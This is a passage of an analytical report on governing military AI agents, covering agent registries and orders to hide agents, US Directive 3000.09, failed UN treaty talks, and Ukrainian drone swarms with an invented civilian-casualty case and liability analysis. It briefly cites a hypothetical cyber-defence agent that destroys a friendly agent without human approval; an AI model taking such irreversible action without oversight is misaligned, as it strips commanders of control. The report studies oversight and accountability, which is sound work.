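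To settle a disagreement like that, an armed force would need to write down in advance which agent or person must check what. A more detailed log would not settle it. Chen and colleagues use a rule of this kind in their research. If one agent makes an error that a second agent was supposed to catch, they attribute the failure to the second agent. In a headquarters, that rule would shift the blame from the planning software to the officer who approved the plan, which would be fair only if the officer had enough time and information to find the error.

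All these studies used civilian tasks, such as answering questions and fixing code, so the percentages may not carry over to military systems. The studies still support the recommendation in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a person stay responsible for important judgements about cause.

### Identities, a registry and human approval

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and keys, so that it can prove which agent it is. Operators would keep a registry of permitted agents and their roles, and regularly compare it with the agents running. The network would refuse any agent or key missing from the registry.

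Suppose the registry for the convoy lists twelve agents, one for each truck, and a scan also finds twelve. Comparing the names, however, shows that one listed agent is missing and one unlisted agent is running. The unlisted agent could be malware, or a helper that another agent created without permission. The missing agent could have crashed, lost its radio link or hidden on command's orders. If the registry also recorded orders to hide, the operator could at least identify that last case.

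Organisations with as many agents as GenAI.mil would have to automate registration. Common standards for agent identity are also unfinished. The US standards institute NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 that drew over 600 formal responses, and its next steps were still a topic for discussion in November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

Operators can use a registry to confirm that an agent belongs on the network, but not that its actions are right. The agencies therefore want a person to approve any high-impact action beforehand. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, would decide which actions need approval. The agencies also want operators to be able to reverse agents' actions and restore an earlier working version. By these standards, Blue-17 in the 28-second scenario should have asked a person before destroying Blue-23,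 since a missile strike cannot be reversed.

The recommendation that a central service check an agent's authority at every request would be the hardest to follow in battle. If the enemy cuts the link, the agent must either stop or rely on the last permission it received. The agencies recommend that agents stop and consult a person when uncertain, but an enemy could then disable them by jamming. The agencies also warn that an attacker can exploit a permission that nobody has rechecked. They do not discuss jamming, so military developers would have to choose between these risks themselves.

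### How civilian agents find one another

Civilian developers have already built ways to control which agents can find each other. Under A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, each agent has a card with its name, address, skills and login requirements. A2A describes three ways to get a card: from a standard address on the agent's web domain, from a registry, or from a developer who supplies it in advance. A registry can also show more detail to some agents than to others. Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* describes a registry in which discovering an agent requires a viewer permission.

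Microsoft's Entra Agent Registry came closer to the NATO design's ability to hide agents. Administrators sorted agents into collections that determined which others each agent could find. For instance, a personnel department's agents could be discoverable only to one another. A separate system controlled what each agent could access. Microsoft began retiring the registry's administration screens in May 2026 and moved these functions to another product, according to *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026).

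Entra also had a quarantine collection, whose members could not discover other agents, whereas the NATO order prevents others from discovering the agent. If command knew which agent the enemy had captured, quarantine would be better because the remaining agents could keep working together.

*A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft by Ericsson engineers, compares fifteen approaches and finds none that suits all five uses it considers. The approaches generally assume that agents have already established trust in some other way. When a card on a website changes, agents that hold a copy receive no notice. Removing a card therefore hides an agent from newcomers but not from agents that have already found it.

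### Keeping hidden agents on the overseers' list

A registry could keep an agent visible to overseers while hiding it from its peers. Command would hold the full list, and each agent would receive only the entries it was allowed to see. In NATO's design, agents discover one another directly, so an order to hide probably has to reach the agent itself. With a registry, command could hide an agent from its peers even when that agent was out of contact, though peers that had stored its details would still have to delete them.

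The full list would be a valuable target because it would name the agents that command was trying to hide. An enemy who could change the list might do even more damage. If the network refuses unlisted agents, deleting the convoy's twelve entries would shut its agents out, and adding one entry could let malware in. Command could sign each entry so that agents would reject forged ones, but signatures would not prevent deletion. Backup copies would help, though each copy would give the enemy another chance to steal the list.

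The list also goes out of date. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* that periodic updates often leave stale information, which can lead agents to choose unsuitable partners. In some of the directories that Jimenez and colleagues describe, each entry expires unless the agent renews it.

A force that expects jamming will find it hard to choose how long registry entries should last. Suppose each truck carries a copy of the registry, entries last 30 minutes, and jamming prevents renewal for two hours. After the first half-hour, the agents would treat one another as unlisted and refuse to cooperate for 90 minutes. If entries lasted 24 hours, the agents could keep working together, but an agent the enemy captured in the first minute would stay listed all day. A compromise would be to reduce an agent's permissions as its entry ages. After 30 minutes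 without renewal, it could still exchange warnings but could no longer delete software or accept a strike task.

### A possible rule for hiding agents

Neither the guidance nor NATO's design sets out how command should use the power to hide agents. The agencies do recommend logging changes to an agent's identity or privileges, and they want expiry times and a record of who granted what when agents delegate authority. The following rule is an inference from that advice and from the earlier cases, and it is untested:

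1. A named officer signs each order to hide agents and gives a reason. In an emergency an automated C2 node may act first, but its order lapses after five minutes unless an officer confirms it.
2. The order specifies which agents to hide and from whom. It never hides them from overseers, and the registry reserves their names so that no other agent can take them.
3. Each order has an expiry time, which the agent tracks on its own clock. A broken link therefore cannot make the order permanent.
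4. The C2 node and the agent both record who gave the order, when, why and for how long. Other agents cannot alter these records.
5. Before an officer signs or confirms the order, the C2 node lists the agreed tasks it affects. The officer decides whether the agent should finish them, hand them over or drop them, and no strike passes to another agent without separate approval.
6. Before a hidden agent rejoins the network, it proves its identity and shows that nobody has altered its software.

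In the three-drone auction, the officer would have learned before hiding drone A that the strike would not happen. When A returned, drone B would have needed a new approval to take over the strike.

Some of these provisions conflict. If an agent tells its partners that it is dropping a task, it may alert a partner captured by the enemy. Command could announce only that the task is cancelled, although malware might still infer the reason. The five-minute limit is a guess. If the officer is out of contact, the agents will reappear after five minutes, possibly during the attack that made command hide them.

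An armed force could test the logs in an exercise. It would hide some agents, jam others and have a third group refuse requests for help, then give an investigator only the logs. If the investigator could not tell which agents had been hidden, which had been jammed and which had refused, the logs would not be good enough to investigate a real failure.

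## US and international rules on human judgement

The Five Eyes guidance is advisory, but the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the whole department. It is the main US policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. Software that plans an attack or allocates tasks is mostly outside the directive's scope or exempt from its strictest check. UN talks on autonomous weapons have also focused on the machine that fires, and they ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

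### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the directive, a weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after activation counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous system attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. An officer who approves a strike on "any air-defence radar in the valley", rather than on one particular radar, has therefore left the selection to the machine.

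Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgement beforehand, by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on, so a person does not have to approve every shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguous phrase from the 2012 version. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, points out that the phrase has been central to the US position at the UN, so changing it would have been a major step.

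The directive sets no minimum time or information for a decision. This flexibility is useful because a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile cannot wait for the kind of approval that suits a drone searching for hours. It also means that the convoy captain, who had twenty seconds and one bad camera angle, could count as exercising judgement.

Some other requirements are more precise. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or else stop or request input from the operator. Its controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the machine will take. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". This is especially important for swarms, because a group of drones can behave in ways that tests of a single drone would not reveal.

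The strictest check is a senior review. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

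- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, under the same two conditions
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers

Under the second exemption, a Patriot battery defending a base, the type of weapon that shot down the Tornado, would probably not need this review. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers. The legislation database AGORA lists it as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

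### Three agents and the directive's wording

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-defence agent | No, it excludes cyberspace capabilities | No |
| Headquarters agent that ranks targets for an officer | Probably not, as it is not a weapon system | No |
| Swarm that reassigns a strike on a target an officer chose | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Swarm that also chooses the target | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Yes, unless exempt |

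The directive explicitly excludes cyber capabilities, as the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already did. An American version of Blue-17 could therefore destroy a friendly agent without falling under the directive. The directive might still apply indirectly to a cyber-defence agent running inside an armed drone, because the drone's testers would have to show that the weapon can withstand failures and outside interference. Those tests ought to cover what happens when the agent shuts down the drone's computer.

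The headquarters agent is harder to classify. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as "cuing potential targets to operators", so the department could treat ranking software as part of the weapon it serves. The software would then have to meet the requirements on testing and human judgement, but it would not need the senior review as long as an officer selects each target. Given the Pentagon's assurance about Agent Network, that programme would not need the senior review either.

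However, the directive does not specify how much of the selection the officer must do. Suppose software narrows 2,000 vehicles to one, and an officer accepts that nomination after ten seconds. Formally, the officer has selected the target. If the officer instead approved all missile launchers in a district as targets, and the software passed each one it found straight to a battery, the software would be selecting the targets, and the software and battery together would be an autonomous weapon.

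The same distinction can hide a lot of delegation in the swarm. If an officer chooses the radar and the drones select only which of them attacks it, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if the choice of drone changes the warhead, angle and time of the strike. An officer who had approved drone A's small missile could argue that an attack by drone B with a larger one broke the intended limits, and that the swarm should have stopped or requested further input. That argument works only if someone had set the choice of missile as one of the swarm's limits.

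Of the three drones in the auction, the directive does not cover the one that watches, because it is an unarmed platform. The directive covers the other two but exempts both from senior review, the jammer because it applies only non-kinetic force to equipment and the attacker because an officer chose the target. No senior official would have to examine how the drones divide the work, although that division determined whether the strike happened and which drone carried it out.

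The department could avoid this by treating the swarm as a single weapon system. The directive uses a Pentagon dictionary's definition of that term, which includes both weapons and the equipment needed to use them. Testers would then have to examine the allocation software too, but the swarm would still be semi-autonomous and so exempt from the senior review.

### An update or an overhaul

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the latest public version dates from January 2023.

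In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for a wider definition of an autonomous weapon system, one that covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one. They say that people still picture a drone or a munition, but that the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets will soon decide what to strike. They also want the United States to experiment with autonomy now, because Russia is already learning from its use in combat.

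Bondar and Mande expect their proposed definition to cover every military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but its wording would leave some out. A headquarters agent that ranks targets can lead to a kill, but the definition would not cover it because an officer intervenes before anyone fires. The definition would cover software that sends drones to attack without human intervention, which the current definition arguably covers already. It would not require anyone to check what a ranking leaves out.

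Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two of the researchers behind the West Point study, want to keep planning software separate from weapon systems. Both used to work on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they divide military action into deciding to start an operation, choosing targets, and using a weapon against them. They place decision-support software in the second category and do not consider it a weapon system. They also regard autonomy as a matter of degree, and think the useful question about a weapon is how much discretion it has. They argue that misunderstanding of this is already affecting policy, and cite dozens of pages of detailed rules in the Senate's draft defence bill.

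They have a practical point. If every agent that could contribute to a kill counted as a weapon, an agent that estimates fuel might need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. With more than half a million agents in the department, such a review would soon become a formality. But in their stages, they assume that people finish choosing targets before handing over to a weapon. Drones that hold a new auction in flight are still dividing up the attack after launch, and if the target list is open, they are also still choosing targets.

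*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours an update. An update could be a separate rule for planning software that leaves the definition of a weapon unchanged. It might require testers to measure which targets or plans the software misses, and headquarters to record how often officers refuse its recommendations. Both requirements could apply whether or not the software counts as a weapon.

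In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid revision could put US troops, allies and partners at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

### Who would own the oversight

The update is a small part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order meant mainly to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. The order goes further than the directive in requiring all AI that the security agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". This requirement covers cyber-defence agents and planning software as well as weapons. Blue-17 would have had difficulty meeting it after losing contact with command, but the order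 does not specify how the requirement applies to an agent that nobody can reach.

Such details may come in later documents. The order called for a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex within 90 days, and for standard testing methods within 120 days. Those documents could matter more for planning agents than a revised directive, though some of them may never be fully public.

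The order also makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable "at every level of command". In context, the obligations concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy. A commander's responsibility for an attack still rests on military law and the law of armed conflict.

The order also reduces suppliers' influence by requiring that no company be able to disable a system that troops depend on, or to change it materially without the government's approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier switching off a tool during a battle, but it removes a possible outside check. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the dispute that preceded the order. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon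 took coercive measures against it in February and March. The department now wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use", so the limits depend on the law and the department's own policies.

Responsibility for the drones themselves is also shifting. In July, Hegseth created a manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service is to set up a matching component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

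An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command's initial capability and 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating its commander. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command needs legislation, but that the memo would let Hegseth delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act. The two officials setting up the command report directly to him. Their one-sentence mission statement covers building unmanned forces fast and cheaply and does not mention human judgement or oversight, but this is weak evidence of how the command will behave.

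Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". The 2023 directive requires the heads of the military departments and of Special Operations Command, which also has some of a service's powers, to test their autonomous weapons, arrange legal reviews and submit the weapons for senior review. The new command could take on the same duties, but the directive does not name it. If the command both develops swarms and shapes how the forces use them, the Pentagon's separate testing office and the three senior reviewers will be the main internal checks on it.

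Its remit also seems to cover only unmanned systems. Another office is responsible for the software that recommends targets at headquarters, so a drone built by one organisation could carry out a faulty plan produced by another's software. The department would need to decide in advance which organisation must test the connection between the software and the drones.

### The UN talks and the November conference

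Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked an expert group to consider the elements of a possible instrument by 2026 but did not give it a mandate to negotiate one. The Red Cross and the UN secretary-general had asked for binding rules by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*.

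Support for negotiations grew quickly as the deadline approached. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft text rose from just over 40 at the start of a session in March 2026 to more than 70 by the end of the week. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted 66 parties to the convention among them, just over half of all its parties. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a United Nations committee.

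Despite this support, the review conference in November did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led a push for states to negotiate one within a year. The talks ended on 21 November with a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The parties will keep talking until 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the outcome to Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both Russia and the United States.

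More than 100 states want new law on autonomous weapons because they believe these weapons raise new problems. The existing rules require feasible precautions, for example, but do not specify how long a weapon may search by itself or how large an area it may cover. A treaty would give states common limits where each can now set its own.

Russia and the United States have long answered that the law of armed conflict already applies to every weapon, so an indiscriminate attack is illegal whether a person or a machine chose the target. US officials have added that autonomy can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. Another objection is that a treaty would not restrain the main military powers if they refused to join it. Supporters of a treaty can point to the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which willing states negotiated outside the CCW. Those bans made the weapons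 harder to defend politically, but several of the countries with the largest armed forces never joined.

Even a successful negotiation might have done little to regulate planning agents. A 2024 draft from the expert group described an autonomous weapon as a combination of "one or more weapons and technological components" that can select and engage a target without human intervention. This definition could cover a whole swarm, including its allocation software, but not a headquarters agent that sends its output to an officer.

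The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI systems, which would include planning software, at every stage of their life. A separate resolution on autonomous weapons passed that month by 166 votes to three and led to consultations in New York. Neither resolution is binding, and neither defines how much judgement a person must exercise.

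Since 2021 the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and for strict limits on the rest, but it has not asked for a ban on decision-support software. In a 2025 submission to the UN secretary-general, it said that such software should support human decisions about the use of force, not replace them. It also said that the people who plan an attack must make the legal judgements themselves, with enough time and information to question what the software recommends. This comes closer than the directive to addressing the situation of an officer with ten seconds to review one nomination, but armed forces can ignore the recommendation.

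### Reviewing a network whose members change

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies before a war begins, starting when a state studies or develops the weapon. Each state carries out its own review and need not publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including modified ones.

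The words "means or method" could extend the weapons review to planning software. A program that ranks targets is not a weapon, but an army that relies on it to decide what to attack has arguably adopted a new method of warfare. Each state decides for itself whether the review applies, so one could review such a program while another bought it as ordinary software without a review.

Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, treat it as a familiar point that battlefield technology is outpacing armed forces. Reviews work best when the system under review stays the same, but a network of agents can change during a single mission even if nobody updates its software.

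Suppose a swarm has 20 drones, five each of four types, and any of them might be missing because of damage, jamming or an order to hide. If drones of the same type are interchangeable, there are 6⁴ − 1 = 1,295 possible teams. If each drone might also run either of two software versions, there are 194,480. These totals leave out the drones' positions, the terrain and the enemy. In the three-drone auction, the full team carried out the strike but every team of two cancelled it, so a reviewer who saw only the full team would have missed this large change.

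The directive calls for a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures differ substantially from those that the officials approved. It does not list changes to a swarm's membership. Unless the original approval specified the swarm's members, a swarm could lose its only jammer or gain drones with larger warheads without clearly needing a new review.

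The directive's rules on testing may be more useful here. They can require extra tests for each new "operating state", which the directive defines broadly as the status of the system. If testers counted the set of drones that can find one another as part of that status, they would have to test what happens when command hides one drone from the others.

Nobody could field-test every one of the 194,480 teams, though simulations could cover many of them. A reviewer could instead approve limits that each armed drone enforces regardless of which other drones are on its team. For example, a drone might be programmed to strike only if an officer's signed order names both the target and that drone's weapon. Testers could then concentrate on whether an individual drone ever breaks the rule. A limit that depends on other drones, such as "attack only while a second camera is watching the target", is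 harder to check because the armed drone has to rely on a message that may be late or false.

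## Ukraine's drone swarms and who answers for a strike

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces were already using armed drones that decide among themselves which one strikes and when, with software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. If such a group killed civilians by mistake, an investigator would look at the operator, the commander, the developer and the state. Each could reply that two drones had made the final decision between themselves.

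### One scout and two bombers

A typical attack uses one reconnaissance drone and two drones carrying small bombs, according to the Journal's report, quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*. An operator gives the drones a zone to search for an enemy position and the command to engage once they spot it. The reconnaissance drone maps a route, and the bombers decide which of them will drop its bombs and when. They can adapt if one runs out of battery. A senior Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had used it with as many as eight, and Swarmer had tested it with 25.

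Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines, about a year before the report, and later to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. Cherevko (2025) reports in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* that the bombers are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs along a trench, and that a crew of three does work that used to need nine. According to a newsletter article, *Drone Swarms Go to War*, each bomber's turn depends on its distance from the target, remaining battery and munitions, and the attack continues until the drones detect that the target is destroyed. An auction could use these factors as scores, but the drones may decide their turns another way.

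The accounts differ on when a person approves the strike. In the Journal's account, the command to engage can come before the drones have found anything, while in the newsletter's, the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video. Fink and Westlake (2026), writing as developers of Swarmer's systems in *NATO Drones*, also describe an operator who confirms the target and makes the final decision. But *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports a different example that Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive, gave to a Ukrainian news outlet. In it, ten drones are assigned to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment "somewhere in a designated area", and nobody confirms a particular tank. Under the US directive, drones that attack only the targets an operator has marked would be semi-autonomous weapons, while drones with advance permission to attack whatever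 they find in an area would be autonomous ones. Different units may well use different arrangements.

### Network overloads and changes in 2026

In early missions the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. Kupriienko defines a swarm as a leaderless group in which every member knows everything about all the others, which helps explain the overload. If each drone sends a separate update to every other drone, three drones need 3 × 2 = 6 messages per round, eight need 56 and 25 need 600. Broadcasting each update to every drone within range takes fewer messages, but the drones still have to share the same radio frequencies. Kupriienko says a swarm can now include up to 690 drones, split into groups, which would also reduce the traffic.

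According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator receives much less information than the drones do and can transmit to them only once a minute, so an order to abort might have to wait up to 60 seconds. Kupriienko says a person can intervene when a single drone goes wrong, but with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". The newsletter, however, says the operator can abort a mission. Both statements could be true if the operator can call off the whole attack but cannot correct one drone during it.

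Swarmer listed its shares on the Nasdaq in March 2026 and raised about $15 million. By May it had spent six or seven months adapting its software to groups of ten or more FPVs, small drones that usually destroy themselves when they hit a target. It had also agreed to build a Ukrainian manufacturer's jam-resistant radios into its next system. In June the American drone maker Powerus announced it would work with Swarmer, which could help it compete for Pentagon orders, according to InternetUA's *Українська технологія для запуску роїв дронів зацікавила Пентагон* (2026). In November Swarmer (2026) gave details of its plan to buy Ratel Robotics, which makes ground robots, and said it intended to sell complete systems directly.

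Ukraine's government is also expanding group control for deliveries. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map, software plans the routes, and the drones fly there without GPS. One battalion doubled its cargo deliveries in a month. The operator takes manual control for the final minutes of each mission, including the drop-off, whereas in Swarmer's reported attacks the drones choose when to release the bombs.

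### What outsiders have confirmed

Many public accounts of the strikes repeat the Journal's article, which relied mainly on one officer and the company, so they are not independent evidence.

Swarmer's own mission count is hard to interpret. Kupriienko put it at more than 70,000 operations in September 2025, in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*. By May 2026 the figure was more than 100,000, and Swarmer (2026) repeated that round number with its results in November. Few of these can have been group strikes. If each unit that frequently used the swarm software did so about a hundred times, it would take 700 such units to reach 70,000. The total probably includes single drones and missions without weapons.

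Analysts told the Journal that this was the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. Researchers cited in SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* thought the missions fell short of a true swarm, in which hundreds of drones would react in real time. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, considered even limited coordination meaningful progress. None of these assessments independently confirms what the drones decided for themselves.

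Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, has also expressed doubt. Rozouvan's *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* quotes him as saying in July 2026 that "swarming software exists, but it is not combat proven yet". He was discussing Russia's forces, and he defined swarming as a coordinated strike without operator involvement. Three drones that attack on an operator's command may not meet that definition. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* similarly argues that drones with machine learning still generally need an operator's guidance, for instance to identify a target.

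It is therefore reasonable to believe that small groups of Ukrainian drones have coordinated strikes, and that people set the task. The evidence about how much the drones decide is much weaker, and there is none about how often they make mistakes.

### An invented strike

The following case is invented and does not describe any known use of Swarmer's software. A major commands a unit with one scout drone and two bomber drones. A sergeant operates the drones and can contact them once a minute.

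| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:00 | Video shows no civilians in the area, and the major approves strikes there until 18:30 |
| 18:10 | The scout finds enemy soldiers in a trench; the sergeant checks the video and orders an attack |
| 18:10 | The drones agree that the first bomber, two minutes away, will strike |
| 18:11 | That bomber's battery fails, and the second bomber takes over the strike |
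| 18:14 | The soldiers leave the trench |
| 18:16 | A family of four enters it to shelter from shelling |
| 18:21 | The second bomber arrives and drops its bombs, killing the family |

The scout has flown on to search the rest of the area, so nobody is watching the trench. The sergeant's screen shows "strike: in progress" the whole time and does not show the new bomber or its arrival time. The handover stays within the limits the major set.

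Benjamin Obese-Jecty, a British MP and former infantry officer, raised this kind of problem in a parliamentary debate reported by Forces News' *AI-powered swarms that pick their own targets*. He worried about how to know that a target is still valid "right up to the last safe moment". In the invented case, a human last looked at the trench eleven minutes before the bombs fell.

Suppose, as a simple model of the delay's effect, that civilians enter the area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that someone enters within *t* minutes of the last look is then 1 − e^(−*t*/120), which is 1.7% for the two minutes the sergeant expected and 8.8% for the eleven minutes that passed. The major's limits allowed both delays, and also allowed a strike at 18:30 based only on the look at 18:00, which would carry a risk of 22%.

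### The operator

The sergeant killed four civilians but almost certainly did not commit a war crime that the International Criminal Court (ICC) could punish. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, makes it a crime to intentionally attack civilians, or to launch an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The sergeant intended to hit soldiers and knew of no civilians nearby.

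Suppose instead that the screen had shown the handover and the new arrival time, and that the sergeant knew villagers often sheltered in that trench when shelling began. A sergeant who saw the risk and still let the strike go ahead would have been reckless, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. ICC judges have read the statute's general requirement of intent and knowledge as excluding it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, held that a reckless attack on civilians could be a war crime but a negligent one could not. Many countries also punish reckless killing as manslaughter or a similar offence.

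The sergeant also had a duty to take precautions, including calling off the attack if it became apparent that the target was no longer military. The sergeant had about ten chances to transmit that order between the handover and the strike, but saw no sign that the target's status had changed, because the scout had left and the screen was uninformative. A national court might still ask why the sergeant sent the scout away before the bombs fell. Doing so could be negligence and a reason for discipline, but a failure to take precautions is not by itself a crime under the Rome Statute.

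If the unit were Ukrainian, the ICC might not hear the case, which would leave it to Ukrainian courts. Ukraine joined the ICC in January 2025 but declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals.

### The commander and Article 28

Article 28 of the Rome Statute can make a commander guilty of crimes that other people commit. For a military commander, a court has to establish that:

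1. The accused was a military commander or effectively acted as one.
2. The accused had effective command or authority, and control, over certain forces.
3. Those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
4. The crime resulted from the accused's failure to control them properly.
5. The accused knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to.
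6. The accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

The words "should have known" make Article 28 attractive for dealing with autonomous weapons, because a commander can be guilty without having intended the crime or known about it. That is a lower mental standard than for the offences that might apply to the sergeant. The major meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the sergeant is the only subordinate involved and committed no crime.

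A prosecutor who tried to treat the drones themselves as a commander's forces would have to show that the drones had committed a war crime. That requires a state of mind, and a drone that hands its task to another because its battery is low has none. The ICC can try only natural persons, and its statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. States would have to change the law to make software a subordinate.

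The sixth condition also makes little sense for a program. A commander can arrest a soldier and hand over the evidence. The closest equivalent for software is to ground the drones and correct the fault, which may prevent another accident but does not punish anyone.

Control is less clear-cut. The major has more control over the drones than over soldiers in one respect, since a programmed limit does not depend on obedience. Control is weaker in another, because the sergeant can reach the drones only once a minute after launch, and soldiers might have noticed the family and held back. The ICC's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2018, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties of a commander far from his troops. The major could make a similar argument, but it would be weaker because armed forces choose to use a weapon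 they can seldom contact, and they can set tighter limits to compensate.

The major could still be directly responsible for approving the attack. The duty to take precautions also applies to planners, and the major allowed half an hour of strikes after looking only once. That might have been a reasonable mistake if earlier missions had gone as planned, but it would look reckless if the major had read two reports of handovers that delayed strikes by ten minutes and had changed nothing.

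Kupriienko also holds whoever assigns the drones' task responsible. He compares the task to a "kill box", a designated area for attacks, and says that person must ensure there are no civilians there, just as with artillery such as the Grad rocket launcher. The comparison is useful because it stops people from blaming the software for a badly chosen area. But a Grad rocket lands within a couple of minutes, so little can change in the area before it hits. Pilots who attack inside a kill box also have to identify their targets first. Drones that search for half an hour need either a fresh check before each strike or an approval that expires much sooner.

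### The developer

The company that wrote the handover rule had more influence over the outcome than the sergeant did. It could have programmed the drones to require new approval if a strike was delayed by more than two minutes, or at least to display the delay.

The company's engineers would rarely be criminally liable. Under the Rome Statute, a person is usually liable for assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and there must also be an underlying crime. An engineer who leaves out a warning by mistake has no such purpose. Prosecutors would have a stronger case under national law if the engineer knew that handovers had already caused civilian deaths and hid the reports from the army.

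Civil liability is more realistic, but weapons suppliers have strong defences. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design faults if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. If US forces had used the drones in the invented case, the developer would therefore want proof that it had told them about delayed handovers. The rule encourages disclosure, which is valuable even if the family's relatives receive no money from the company.

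The bomber's maker and the software company might also blame each other, because the first supplied the faulty battery and the second wrote the rule that turned a battery fault into a late strike. If one company sold the complete system, as Swarmer plans to do, it could not so easily blame a separate manufacturer.

### The state

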